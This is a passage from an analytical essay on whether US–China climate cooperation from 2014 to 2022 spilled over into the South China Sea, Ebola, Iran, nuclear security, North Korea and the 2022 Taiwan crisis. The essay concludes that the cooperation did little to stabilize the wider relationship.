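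The tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. It also found that no feature in the Spratlys qualified for an economic zone, and that piling sand on a reef could not give it one. It did not decide who owned the islands. China had refused to take part and called the award null and void. The next day, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China Adheres to the Position of Settling Through Negotiation the Relevant Disputes* (2016), which traced the dispute to Philippine "invasion and illegal occupation". The United States said the award bound both parties. Relations were already strained because, four days before the award, Washington and Seoul had announced a missile defence system in South Korea that China strongly opposed.

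China's five ships were at RIMPAC when the award came out and stayed until the exercise ended on 4 August. The head of the US Navy, John Richardson, went ahead with a visit to China, where his counterpart, Wu Shengli, told him that China would not leave its construction in the Spratlys half finished. That week the Chinese air force announced that it had flown bombers near Scarborough Shoal, a reef China had taken from Philippine control in 2012. On 25 July Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, met Xi in Beijing to prepare for the summit. The same day, in Laos, Kerry joined the Japanese and Australian foreign ministers in calling on China and the Philippines to respect the award, but he also told Wang he would encourage the new Philippine president to talk to Beijing.

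China held back from building at Scarborough Shoal, which American commanders had expected for months, and from declaring an air defence zone over the South China Sea like the one it had declared over the East China Sea in 2013. The US navy announced no freedom of navigation operation in the South China Sea between 10 May and 21 October, a gap of 164 days. The two previous gaps, counting from the Lassen's operation, were 95 and 101 days.

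The climate partnership may partly explain this restraint, but several other explanations are at least as good. Xi was about to host the G20 for the first time and did not want a confrontation to spoil it. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines on 30 June, wanted better relations with China, so Beijing had a chance to make the award matter less by being patient. The United States wanted to allow time for diplomacy after its ally's legal victory. For these reasons, both governments would probably have behaved in much the same way without the Paris Agreement.

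As far as the public record shows, neither side threatened to withhold climate action over the South China Sea. China could have delayed joining the Paris Agreement until Washington dropped its support for the arbitration award, and the United States could have made its own participation depend on China's compliance with the award. But both wanted the agreement in force for their own reasons, so a threat to stay out would have hurt the government that made it. In Hangzhou, Obama told Xi that China should meet its obligations under the law of the sea, and Xi answered that China would defend its sovereignty. They submitted their documents for joining the agreement the same day, which makes this one of the period's clearest examples of climate cooperation being insulated from a security dispute.

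### Did climate buy American restraint?

Some American critics thought the Obama administration had let China have its way at sea to protect cooperation elsewhere. The American Foreign Policy Council argued more generally that the need for diplomacy on common threats had limited Obama's willingness to confront Beijing and defend key American interests. If true, this would support the weak claim, because the anchor idea predicts that a government will avoid confrontation to protect climate talks. The critics and the idealists of 2009 would then disagree only about whether avoiding confrontation was worthwhile.

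The most specific evidence is an April 2016 Navy Times report that Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, wanted to challenge China's islands more forcefully and had met resistance from the White House. Two unnamed defence officials said that Rice had ordered military leaders not to comment publicly on the South China Sea before Xi's visit to Washington on 31 March, to give the two presidents "maximum political maneuvering space". Obama and Xi issued their joint climate statement during that visit.

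The administration and the Pentagon denied that there had been a gag order, as International Business Times' *South China Sea Controversy* reported. Harris said that any suggestion of a disconnect between his command and the White House was "simply not true" (Daily Caller News Foundation's *Navy Admiral Blasts ‘Sensationalist’ Reporting, Denies Any ‘Gag Order’ From White House*), though a serving officer could hardly have said anything else. An official had told Navy Times that the White House coordinated what agencies said about China, as it did on every other subject, which comes close to confirming the story in milder words.

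The White House probably asked commanders to keep quiet for a few weeks. But the report named nuclear non-proliferation and trade as the administration's other business with China, and did not mention climate. The restraint also applied mostly to public statements. Two American warships carrying marines crossed the South China Sea in late March with little publicity, and the patrol past Fiery Cross followed in May.

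In September 2016, after the Hangzhou summit, Navy Times reported that the White House had told Pentagon leaders to stop using the phrase "great power competition" about China. A senior official defended this by saying that no slogan could describe such a complicated relationship, and pointed to progress on climate and global health. The official's defence connected climate with how Washington talked about a military rival, but it is weak evidence of a concession at sea. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, replied "We are. Absolutely right" when a senator asked whether the United States was in a great power competition with China.

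Ash Carter later agreed with part of the critics' case. In *Reflections on American Grand Strategy in Asia*, he wrote that Washington had often backed down in the face of Chinese bullying since the end of the Cold War. He blamed an economic policy, much older than the climate partnership, under which Americans gave up skilled jobs for cheap goods.

The dates of the patrols don't fit the charge well either. Before the Lassen, the US Navy had not gone within 12 nautical miles of a Chinese-held feature in the Spratlys since 2012, and the Pentagon had reportedly pressed for months before the White House agreed. The gap in patrols therefore began before the climate partnership. The White House seems to have waited until Xi had gone home, but not until the Paris conference was over, as one would expect if climate had been its main worry. The next patrol, in January 2016, came between the conference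 and the signing ceremony, and the one in May came 18 days after the signing.

The timing of one arms sale to Taiwan looks more suspicious. On 16 December 2015, four days after the Paris conference adopted the climate agreement, the Obama administration announced a $1.83 billion package, the first in four years. It may have delayed the announcement until the conference ended, or it may equally have wanted to notify Congress before the holidays and well ahead of Taiwan's election in January. Nobody involved seems to have said that climate was the reason for the timing, and one coincidence among several dates is weak evidence.

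The administration was also strengthening its position in the region. It started a five-year, $425 million programme to help Southeast Asian countries watch and patrol their waters (CNAS 2016), and Carter visited American aircraft carriers in the South China Sea in November 2015 and April 2016. These steps don't rule out restraint on patrols, but they make it unlikely that the administration struck a general bargain to stay quiet about the South China Sea in exchange for emission cuts.

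Suspicion of such a bargain fell mainly on Kerry. He called for diplomacy in the dispute during a visit to New Delhi, and on the eve of the Hangzhou summit the analyst Andrew Shearer said the statement "risks reducing deterrence" (Jewish World Review). Four years later, Thomas Wright reported in *The risk of John Kerry following his own China policy* that Kerry considered climate by far the most important issue between the two countries, but also believed the United States had stood firm while he was secretary of state. Most of Joe Biden's other advisers opposed trading concessions for climate action, because China would then have a reason to hold back on climate until it received them.

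China gained little in these years from any such method. The United States toned down its language around two summits and perhaps went a few months without a patrol, but both had other likely causes. There is even less evidence that China showed restraint in return. It completed its islands, armed them and rejected the award, and no one has identified a decision China made at sea because of the climate work.

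## Epidemics and nuclear dangers

A virus or a stolen nuclear weapon, like climate change, could harm both the United States and China. The two governments mostly wanted the same outcome on these dangers, while their interests in the South China Sea were opposed. Anything they had learned from working together on climate should therefore have been easier to apply to epidemics and nuclear security than to the South China Sea.

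In Beijing on 27 January 2016, six weeks after the Paris conference, Kerry recalled how the two countries had surprised the world on climate change (*Remarks With Chinese State Councilor Yang Jiechi*, 2016). He also listed Afghanistan, counterterrorism, Ebola and the Iran nuclear agreement as successes, and told Yang he looked forward to working "in the same way" on North Korea. This may be the closest a senior official came in public to using the climate partnership to ask for help with something else, though climate was one of five examples. At a joint appearance with Wang in Washington a month later, Kerry said the two countries had been able to cooperate where their interests and values agreed, and he credited frank dialogue for it (*Remarks on North Korea, the South China Sea and other topics*, 2016).

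### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. According to the National Health Commission's *How did the Chinese medical team help Africa fight Ebola?* (2015), China sent its first public health teams to the three countries on 11 August 2014 and a laboratory team of 59 to Sierra Leone on 16 September. In late summer, about two months before the Joint Announcement, Susan Rice travelled to Beijing to propose on Obama's behalf that China join the United States in fighting the epidemic, according to Cabestan's *China and Africa's Soft Security*.

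China also had its own reasons to act. Huang (2017) points out in *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* that China accounted for almost half of Sierra Leone's trade, that its companies had $15 billion of work in West Africa, and that it wanted to improve its image there. The government also feared that an imported case would spoil the international events it was hosting in 2014, including the APEC summit in Beijing that November.

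By late November 2014 China had offered 750 million yuan (about $123 million), its largest response to a humanitarian crisis abroad, and eventually sent about 1,200 medical staff. The American effort was far larger. Klain, who coordinated it from the White House, put it at more than 10,000 people on the ground, with $5.4 billion from Congress for work abroad and preparedness at home (*Lessons from the West African Ebola Response*, 2020). By Huang's count, the United States set up 15 treatment units with 1,700 beds, and China set up one with 100.

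Obama complained publicly that China was paying too little toward the fight against Ebola, and Huang thinks such criticism helps explain why China quickly did more. Obama was saying this by October 2014, when Podesta and Stern were still trying to get the Chinese to provide figures for the climate deal. He evidently didn't think he had to keep quiet about Ebola to protect the deal.

The two countries did some work together in West Africa. In Sierra Leone, American and Chinese staff worked side by side in a Chinese laboratory, which Rice (2020) later recalled with approval in *Six Crises*. In Liberia, the US Air Force lent large forklifts to unload Chinese supplies. Chinese soldiers also trained a company of Liberian engineers, who then helped the US Army build a treatment centre.

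But there was little joint planning. Cabestan, who did fieldwork in all three countries in 2019, found that each government built its own treatment centres on its own timetable and that they duplicated some of each other's work. A Chinese company also used information from the patent for ZMapp, an experimental American treatment, to make a similar drug, and American officials worried about infringement until the company signed an agreement with ZMapp's developer in 2015.

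The more formal cooperation came after the Joint Announcement. In June 2015 the two governments signed a memorandum on infectious diseases. On 25 September, the day of the cyber agreement, the American aid agency and China's commerce ministry signed another on coordinating their aid to Africa. The two countries' disease control agencies later helped the African Union's new one, Africa CDC, with disease surveillance and training.

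The epidemic had just shown that Africa needed a disease control agency, and that alone is enough to explain why both countries supported one, though the order of events would also fit spillover. The September memorandum was probably also a product of Xi's state visit, like much else that week. Health officials and aid agencies did the work, and neither Rice nor Cabestan credits the climate talks with any part in it.

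### From SARS to COVID-19

The two countries' health agencies had worked together for about a decade before Ebola. In February 2020 Jennifer Bouey, an epidemiologist at the RAND Corporation, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that this cooperation grew out of SARS, a respiratory disease that emerged in southern China in 2002, infected more than 8,000 people and killed more than 700. The Chinese government concealed the outbreak at first, but afterwards it invested heavily in its own CDC and in disease surveillance, with American help. Specialists from the two countries later worked together on HIV, several kinds of influenza and finally Ebola.

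The Ebola response was therefore one more project in an existing partnership. Cooperation spread from one disease to the next, as people who repeatedly faced the same kind of problem built up trust and training. That effect is much narrower than what specialists in 2009 expected from climate work.

Even this narrower effect did not last. Bouey said the relationship had faltered in the previous couple of years because of tensions between the two countries. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo an international emergency in July 2019, the United States and China did not coordinate their responses there, according to Cabestan.

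The American government had also been withdrawing its specialists from China. The US CDC's staff there fell from about 47 people in January 2017 to about 14, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. Linda Quick, who advised a programme that trained Chinese epidemiologists to investigate outbreaks, left during a bitter trade dispute after learning that her post would end in September 2019, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020). *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) found that Joe Biden had overstated the total cut, but that no American staff remained in the jobs that mattered most for a new virus.

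It is hard to know whether a fully staffed office would have made much difference when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019. Chinese rules kept local officials from discussing the outbreak without the central government's approval, and from 3 to 20 January 2020 investigators assured the public that spread between people was limited. Americans in Beijing might have heard the truth sooner from Chinese colleagues, but they could not have made the government publish it.

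Klain, a Democrat who also criticised Trump's response, told the House committee that China had "failed the test of transparency and cooperation". Bouey said that Chinese scientists, who had looked up to their American counterparts, were hurt and surprised when Washington restricted travel without offering much help. A WHO mission to China later in February did include two American government experts.

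After that the two governments mostly blamed each other. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused China of censoring doctors and journalists, Trump began saying "Chinese virus", and in March China announced it would expel American reporters from three newspapers, as Taylor reported for Reuters.

The failure to cooperate on COVID-19 provides little direct evidence about the climate partnership, which had already broken down. It is more relevant to the general idea of cooperation as an anchor. Cooperation on disease had a longer history than the climate partnership and more people working on it day to day, and a pandemic threatened both countries at once. If earlier work on disease could not secure cooperation on the next epidemic once relations had soured, it is difficult to see why work on climate would have secured it.

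### The Iran agreement

On 14 July 2015, the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany and Russia reached an agreement with Iran that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement came eight months after the Joint Announcement, but the same six countries had been making joint proposals to Iran since 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*. The State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (July 2014) already included a commitment by Washington and Beijing to seek a long-term settlement.

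China's most distinctive contribution concerned an unfinished reactor at Arak, which Iran could have used to produce plutonium for a bomb. The negotiators agreed to redesign the reactor instead of demolishing it. The new design would cut its plutonium output from 10 kilograms to less than one, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Radio Zamaneh reported that Wang Yi told reporters on the day of the agreement that China had proposed modifying the reactor. He had reason to claim credit, but Kerry later confirmed that China had taken "a leading role" on Arak.

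The US Department of Energy and the China Atomic Energy Authority co-chaired the group that would oversee the redesign of Iran's Arak reactor. Under the statement of intent published by Iran Watch, the Chinese agency would deal with Iran on the group's behalf. The Americans would review the design and the fuel to check that the reactor met the terms of the agreement, according to *State Department Spokesman Mark Toner's Statement on Redesign of Iran's Arak Reactor*. The two countries cooperated more closely on this than they had on Ebola, because their agencies shared responsibility for one technical job that neither could easily finish alone. Iran would probably not have let American engineers lead the project, and the other governments would not have accepted a new design without American approval.

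Some of the same American officials also worked on both issues. Kerry led the Iran negotiations. Moniz, the energy secretary, handled much of the technical bargaining, and he had joined Stern and Podesta for the climate talks in Beijing a year earlier. Goodwill from the climate talks could conceivably have helped. But their Chinese counterparts on Arak came from the foreign ministry and the atomic energy authority, while Xie's planning commission ran climate policy. When Kerry spoke of the two agreements in 2016, he listed them as separate achievements.

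China also had its own reasons to want an agreement. It bought much of its oil from the Persian Gulf, where an American or Israeli attack on Iran might have disrupted shipping, and the United States had sanctioned Chinese companies for trading with Iran. The redesign would bring work to China's nuclear industry. Iran's vice-president, Ali Akbar Salehi, met officials of the China National Nuclear Corporation in Beijing within weeks of the deal.

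Russia also helped negotiate the Iran nuclear agreement and took away most of Iran's enriched uranium, although it had no climate partnership with the United States and was under American sanctions over Ukraine. Since Russia cooperated on Iran despite such bad relations with the United States, China hardly needed trust from the climate talks to do the same.

The Arak project outlasted the Obama administration. In April 2017, China and Iran were about to sign contracts for the redesign, and the United States still co-chaired the working group, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *With nuclear deal holding, Iran and China sign reactor redesign contract*. Trump took the United States out of the nuclear agreement in May 2018. He objected to its terms and to Iran's conduct, so the withdrawal had little to do with US–China relations.

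### Nuclear security

Nuclear security means keeping nuclear and radioactive material from thieves and terrorists. The two countries' most visible project in this field was a training centre in Beijing, which opened on 18 March 2016, according to China Daily's *Leaders say working together on security crucial for stability* (2016). Less than two weeks later, Obama and Xi issued their statement on nuclear security and their third climate statement on the same day.

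The nuclear security work began before the climate partnership, so the dates do not suggest that the partnership led to it. In the Belfer Center's *China Makes Significant Nuclear Security Pledges at 2016 Summit*, Hui Zhang, a specialist in China's nuclear programme, traces the centre to the first nuclear security summit, which Obama hosted in 2010. Builders broke ground in October 2013, four months before Stern first raised joint emission targets with Xie. Also in March 2016, China converted a small research reactor from highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use in a bomb, to a safer fuel. That project had begun just after the 2010 summit.

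The statement of 31 March contained some newer commitments. Obama and Xi announced that their officials had held a first round of nuclear security talks in Stockholm in February and would meet every year. They also promised to work together against nuclear smuggling and to convert more reactors of the same type, one in Shenzhen and others in Ghana and Nigeria.

China went further at the 2016 summit itself, where it joined six "gift baskets", the diplomats' term for extra pledges made by groups of countries. It had never joined one before. One of the six committed China to follow international guidelines in its own rules and to let foreign experts review its security from time to time. Zhang saw this as a clear change from China's behaviour at the previous three summits.

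The change in 2016 is the best candidate for spillover in this field because it followed both the Joint Announcement and Paris. But Zhang links China's progress to a decade of technical cooperation with the United States on nuclear security, and does not mention climate. The 2016 summit was also the last in the series, so governments that wanted credit for such pledges had to make them then. The technical cooperation continued for a while without the climate partnership. American and Chinese scientists helped convert the reactor in Ghana in the summer of 2017, weeks after Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement.

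When the two presidents spoke to the press that afternoon, each listed their successes. Obama (2016), in *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China*, started with nuclear security and went on to North Korea and climate. Xi started with Paris and went on to Iran. Neither suggested that one success had led to another, though Xi thought that together they showed the "enormous potential" of his new model of relations. Different agencies had worked on each subject for years because each government saw a danger to itself, and the presidents presented the results together when they met. This was parallel cooperation, which looks exactly like spillover in a list of achievements. The resemblance helps explain why officials could sincerely describe climate as a pillar of everything else.

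All of this work concerned weapons that terrorists, Iran or North Korea might use. The two governments agreed on very little about their own arsenals, where trust would have mattered more, until 2024, when they reached an understanding that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### North Korea and THAAD

North Korea was a harder problem because the two governments both wanted it to give up its nuclear weapons but disagreed about how to make it do so. China feared that severe sanctions might bring down the North Korean government, which could send refugees into China and perhaps bring American troops to its border.

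North Korea carried out its fourth nuclear test on 6 January 2016. Three weeks later, Kerry asked Yang for the kind of cooperation they had achieved on climate. That day the two governments agreed that the UN Security Council should pass a significant new resolution, but *US, China agree on need for new UN measure on North Korea* (Brunnstrom and Rajagopalan, 2016) reported few signs of concrete progress. Wang Yi insisted that passing events would not change China's position, according to TASS's *China says new UN resolution on DPRK should not provoke aggravation*.

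China then accepted considerably tougher sanctions. On 2 March it voted for Resolution 2270, which required countries to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea and restricted its exports of coal and iron. Kerry had predicted that the resolution would go beyond any earlier one. The resolution also contained a large exception for trade that supported people's livelihoods, and China's imports of North Korean coal rose that year.

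Between Kerry's visit and the vote, North Korea launched a long-range rocket, and the United States and South Korea announced that they would discuss deploying THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system that shoots down missiles near the end of their flight. China objected mainly to the system's radar, which it thought could reach deep into Chinese territory and help the United States track Chinese missiles. Beijing may have hoped that tougher sanctions would make THAAD seem unnecessary. The rocket launch and the threat of THAAD explain China's shift toward tougher sanctions better than Kerry's appeal to the climate partnership, which China had already heard without changing its position.

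If China was trying to head off THAAD, it failed. Washington and Seoul announced on 8 July 2016 that they would deploy the system. In August the Security Council could not agree on a statement condemning another North Korean missile launch, because China wanted the text to oppose new missile defences in the region. This was reverse linkage, but between two closely related security questions. China kept cooperating on climate. On 3 September in Hangzhou, Xi told Obama that he opposed the deployment, and their countries joined the Paris Agreement the same day. China retaliated mainly against South Korea, whose shops and tourist trade suffered badly in 2017.

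North Korea conducted its fifth nuclear test six days after the Hangzhou ceremony. On 30 November the Security Council passed Resolution 2321, which partly closed the gap in the March resolution by capping North Korea's coal exports at about $400 million or 7.5 million tonnes a year, whichever was lower.

China voted for the UN Security Council resolution that followed each of North Korea's six nuclear tests, but the Council took longer to act during the climate partnership's best years than at other times. One might expect it to have acted faster in those years if climate cooperation had made it easier for the United States and China to agree on North Korea.

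| Nuclear test | Resolution | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718, 14 October 2006 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874, 12 June 2009 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094, 7 March 2013 | 23 |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270, 2 March 2016 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321, 30 November 2016 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375, 11 September 2017 | 8 |

Speed is a crude measure. The two resolutions of 2016 were much tougher than the earlier ones, so they took longer to negotiate, and the quarrel over THAAD probably added to the second delay. But the resolution of September 2017 was tougher still. It limited North Korea's oil imports and banned its textile exports, and the Council passed it in eight days, three months after Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. By then North Korea had tested missiles that could reach the United States, and Trump was threatening North Korea with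 war and China with trade measures.

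## The partnership after 2016: US withdrawals and the suspension over Taiwan

On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, which he called "very unfair at the highest level". By then little remained of the climate partnership. Before it was clear that Trump would try to leave, Ewing observed in *U.S.-China Climate Relations* that the new president had taken climate change off the bilateral agenda completely.

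Official climate cooperation broke down three times between 2017 and 2026. In 2017 and 2025 it ended because a new American president did not want it. In August 2022 China suspended it over Taiwan, although President Biden strongly supported it. A change of president shows whether cooperation had support outside one administration. The suspension tests the weak claim more directly, because climate contact was supposed to steady relations in that kind of crisis.

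### A president who did not want it

The Climate Change Working Group lapsed without a dispute. It had reported to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which Trump and Xi replaced in April 2017 with four new dialogues, none of them on climate. The new dialogues covered diplomacy and security, economics, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and social and cultural issues.

Leaving the Paris Agreement took longer. A country could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect for it, and then had to wait another year. The United States gave notice on the first possible day, 4 November 2019, and left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost to Joe Biden. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again on 19 February 2021. The country was formally outside the agreement for 107 days, but its government had ignored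 it for almost four years.

Because Obama had made his promises without Congress, Trump could drop them without its approval. Trump began dismantling the Clean Power Plan, on which the American target partly depended, and stopped paying into the Green Climate Fund. David Victor had wondered in 2014 whether the deal belonged to Obama or to the United States, and within three years it was fairly clear that it had belonged to Obama. Trust between the envoys could not help, since Stern had left his post in 2016 and Trump had no stake in the relationship between Stern and Xie.

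The Clean Energy Research Center did better for a while. The two governments had founded it in 2009 to fund joint research on clean technology, and it supported about 1,100 researchers. Obama and Xi extended its mandate to 2020 as part of the Joint Announcement. After Trump took office, China's science minister, Wan Gang, checked with the new energy secretary, Rick Perry, that Washington still wanted the centre, and it continued at a lower level. It closed under Biden, although he favoured climate cooperation. Its founders had feared that the partners would fall out over patents, but they did not, and no dispute went to arbitration. The more likely reason for the closure is that joint technology research with China had become hard to defend in Washington, whoever was president.

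### Did losing climate make the rest worse?

Relations deteriorated quickly after the partnership ended. The Trump administration officially identified China as a "strategic competitor" in 2017, as Yu Xiaodong recounts in *Positive Breakthroughs*, a Chinese podcast on the history of climate cooperation. In July 2018 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and China imposed the same tariff on an equal value of American goods. Over the next year the tariffs spread to most trade between the two countries. A truce in January 2020 left most of them in place.

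One would expect this order of events if climate had been an anchor for the relationship. Ewing thought that its removal had deprived the two countries of a valuable way to build confidence, and Yu recalls that many had hoped climate would become a "new anchor" as trade lost that role.

But Trump had campaigned in 2016 on both leaving Paris and confronting China over trade. His election is therefore a common cause of the two breakdowns, just as a summit can be a common cause of two agreements. The complaints behind the tariffs, such as those about forced technology transfer and hacking, also predated his presidency.

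Biden's presidency is a rough test of whether losing climate contact did much to cause the trade war. He restored climate cooperation in 2021, but he kept Trump's tariffs and added controls on exports of advanced technology to China. If the loss of contact had been a major cause, restoring it should have eased the trade war at least a little, and there is no sign that it did.

The withdrawal also tests the 2009 warning by Lieberthal and Sandalow that a failure to cooperate on climate could bring significant new tensions. The American exit was a clear case of such a failure, yet China treated it more as an opportunity than an injury, and used it to present itself as the responsible power. Over the next few years the two countries quarrelled about tariffs, technology, Hong Kong and the pandemic. This suggests that even the modest benefit of climate cooperation, removing a possible source of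 conflict, was fairly small by then. It may have been larger in 2009, when the two governments were still fighting over who had to cut emissions. Under the Paris Agreement each country chose its own target, which left them less to fight about.

### What outlasted Obama

California kept working with China throughout. The state had signed a climate agreement with Xie's planning commission in 2013. Governor Jerry Brown signed another with China in 2018, and his successor, Gavin Newsom, renewed it with China's environment ministry in April 2022. Brown also founded an institute at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019 to support this cooperation. Joanna Lewis, a clean energy specialist at Georgetown University, told Wallace (2022) that American states do not normally sign such agreements with China's central government. She thought that state agencies and universities were "somewhat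 insulated" from the tensions between the two countries.

California has no navy and no policy on Taiwan, and it does not set tariffs, so Beijing had little to punish it for. For the same reason, California's climate cooperation with China could do almost nothing to calm disputes over naval activity, Taiwan or tariffs.

Personal contacts lasted too. Betty Wang and Taylah Bland write in *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation* that Kerry and Xie stayed in frequent touch even in the worst periods. When Biden made Kerry his climate envoy in 2021, China brought Xie back, and by April the two men had issued a joint statement in Shanghai, probably sooner than two envoys who had never met could have.

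China mostly kept the promises it had made to Obama, or replaced them with stronger ones. The new targets in the table come from Yu, and the finding on climate aid comes from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

| China's promise, 2014–2015 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 | Xi promised in September 2020 that they would peak before 2030, with carbon neutrality before 2060 |
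| Around 20% of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | Xi raised the target to 25% in December 2020 |
| Carbon dioxide per unit of GDP 60–65% below 2005 by 2030 | Xi raised the target to more than 65% in December 2020 |
| National emissions trading from 2017 | Trading began in July 2021 |
| 20 billion yuan to help developing countries | China had delivered only a small fraction by late 2023 |

A stronger target does not by itself lower emissions, and governments usually raise targets they already expect to beat. Still, Kerry said in August 2022 that China had "generally speaking, outperformed its commitments" (Varvitsioti and Williams, 2022). He was trying to bring Beijing back into talks at the time, so he had a reason to be generous. China's record was worst on the promise that would have cost it money without helping its own air or industry.

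Xi announced the stronger targets in late 2020, when there was no climate partnership and relations were at their worst in decades. China evidently did not need American cooperation to go further. That was good for the climate, but it also meant that Beijing could end the cooperation without abandoning its climate policy.

### The oasis and the desert

On 1 September 2021, during two days of talks with Xie in Tianjin, Kerry spoke to Wang Yi by video link. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. He said that climate "cannot be divorced from the overall situation of China-U.S. relations".

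Wang also said the United States should stop treating China as a threat and a rival, and should respond to the "two lists" and "three bottom lines", which China had presented to American diplomats that July. These demands included an end to sanctions on Chinese officials and respect for China's political system and sovereignty.

Kerry could not have offered any of this, because his job covered only climate. He told reporters the next day that climate was "not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon". *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out of global warming* (Stanway, 2021) reports that Washington had long hoped to keep climate separate from disputes over trade, human rights and the origins of COVID-19, whereas Beijing believed they should be dealt with together.

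In April 2013, Kerry and the Chinese had called climate work a way to strengthen cooperation overall. By 2021 he was asking only that it be kept separate from the two countries' other disputes. He may not have given up the older hope entirely, since according to the Chinese account he said that climate work could "create opportunities for addressing difficulties" in the wider relationship. The State Department's account, as Stanway reports it, includes no such remark, only a request that China do more to cut its emissions.

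The two American positions are hard to reconcile. If good relations on climate can improve relations on Taiwan or trade, then the subjects are connected, and bad relations on Taiwan or trade can presumably harm cooperation on climate. Wang's argument relied on this second effect. It resembled what Chinese officers had said for years about military contacts, that trust between the governments had to come before practical cooperation.

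But his threat had a limit. Alex Wang, a climate specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Stanway that tensions with the United States should not slow China down if, as its leaders had always said, they acted on climate because it benefited China. By that reasoning, Beijing could end climate talks with the United States, but it would have hurt itself by burning more coal in retaliation.

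For the time being, the two governments kept talking about climate. On 10 November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, Kerry and Xie announced a joint declaration on coal, methane and forests, and agreed to set up a new working group, the first since the old one lapsed in 2017. Five days later Biden and Xi held a long summit by video, so a climate agreement again came just before a meeting of the two presidents.

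The working group was slow to start. In Wallace's June 2022 interviews, Lewis said that official climate engagement was much smaller than under Obama. Michael Davidson of the University of California, San Diego, said that the two sides had once been able to "compartmentalize environmental cooperation, but that appears to have broken down". Two months later, China suspended climate talks with the United States over Taiwan.

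### August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. She was the most senior American politician to visit in 25 years. President Biden had said publicly that the military thought the trip was a bad idea, but a president cannot order the Speaker not to travel. China held large live-fire exercises around the island, and on 5 August it announced eight measures against the United States.

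*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures in Response to Nancy Pelosi's Visit* (2022) lists China's military measures first. China cancelled talks between senior commanders, annual defence policy talks, and the maritime safety meetings that dated from 1998. It also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, cross-border crime and drugs. The eighth measure suspended talks on climate change.

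China's suspension of climate talks is the strongest evidence against the weak claim. Three days into the most dangerous crisis over Taiwan since the 1990s, China cut off the contact that was supposed to help in bad times. Nobody appears to have tried using the climate channel to ease the crisis first. According to *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*, a news report from that month, climate had stayed open to cooperation for years while other tensions rose. That insulation did not hold in a dispute over what Beijing considers its own territory.

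The partnership of 2022 may have been too thin to test the anchor idea fairly, and the fuller one of 2016 might have held. The rest of the list makes this less likely, because China also cancelled the maritime safety meetings, which had gone on for 24 years. Ships and aircraft from both countries were operating close to Taiwan at the time.

In the earlier disputes over arms sales and hacking, China had retaliated mostly in the field where it felt wronged, but in 2022 it also retaliated in fields unrelated to Taiwan, such as drugs and climate.

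### Why climate was easy to suspend

All eight measures affected things the Americans valued more than the Chinese did, or had asked for more often. The list left out trade, where China would have lost export earnings.

Climate suited this purpose well because the Biden administration had made it a priority and had repeatedly said so. Kerry had travelled to China twice in 2021 to ask for more ambitious Chinese targets, and no Chinese envoy had gone to Washington with a similar request. Washington was therefore certain to notice when Beijing suspended the talks. Kerry called the suspension "disappointing and misguided", E&E News reported, and by the end of the month he was asking Beijing to resume the talks.

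Beijing gave up very little by suspending the talks. China had set its targets at home and could go on pursuing them, which a government spokesperson promised to do "with undiminished efforts". It could still negotiate with other countries at the UN. The Glasgow working group had hardly started, so there were no joint projects to abandon. And because China had only suspended the talks, it could later offer to resume them and appear cooperative.

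The suspension carried some risk to China's reputation, because China wanted to be seen as the developing countries' friend and the next UN climate conference was less than 100 days away. Kerry targeted this weakness when he said that the decision "punishes the world, particularly the developing world". Xie answered in an interview with China Daily that the United States was fully responsible for the situation. In 2015 he had written to Stern that their work was a model for other parts of the relationship. Seven years later he was defending his government's decision to stop that work because of a dispute elsewhere in the relationship, which shows how little an envoy's goodwill could do once Taiwan was involved.

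China probably responded differently in 2022 than in 2016 because it had less to lose from suspending cooperation. In 2016, Xi went ahead with the Hangzhou ceremony despite the tribunal's award and the plan for THAAD because he wanted the Paris Agreement in force and a successful G20. In 2022, there was no joint outcome that he needed. China also saw Pelosi's visit as a greater provocation than the tribunal's award.

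Cooperation in one area works well to stabilize a wider relationship only if losing it would hurt both governments. If it would hurt only one, the other can gain leverage by threatening to end it. That leverage grows each time the first government says how much the cooperation matters, as American officials had done for years about climate.

The suspension had little identifiable effect as a means of pressure. The United States did not change its policy on Taiwan. Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of flying to Taipei, but the prospect of more Chinese military exercises explains that choice better than the loss of climate talks.

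### From Bali to Sunnylands

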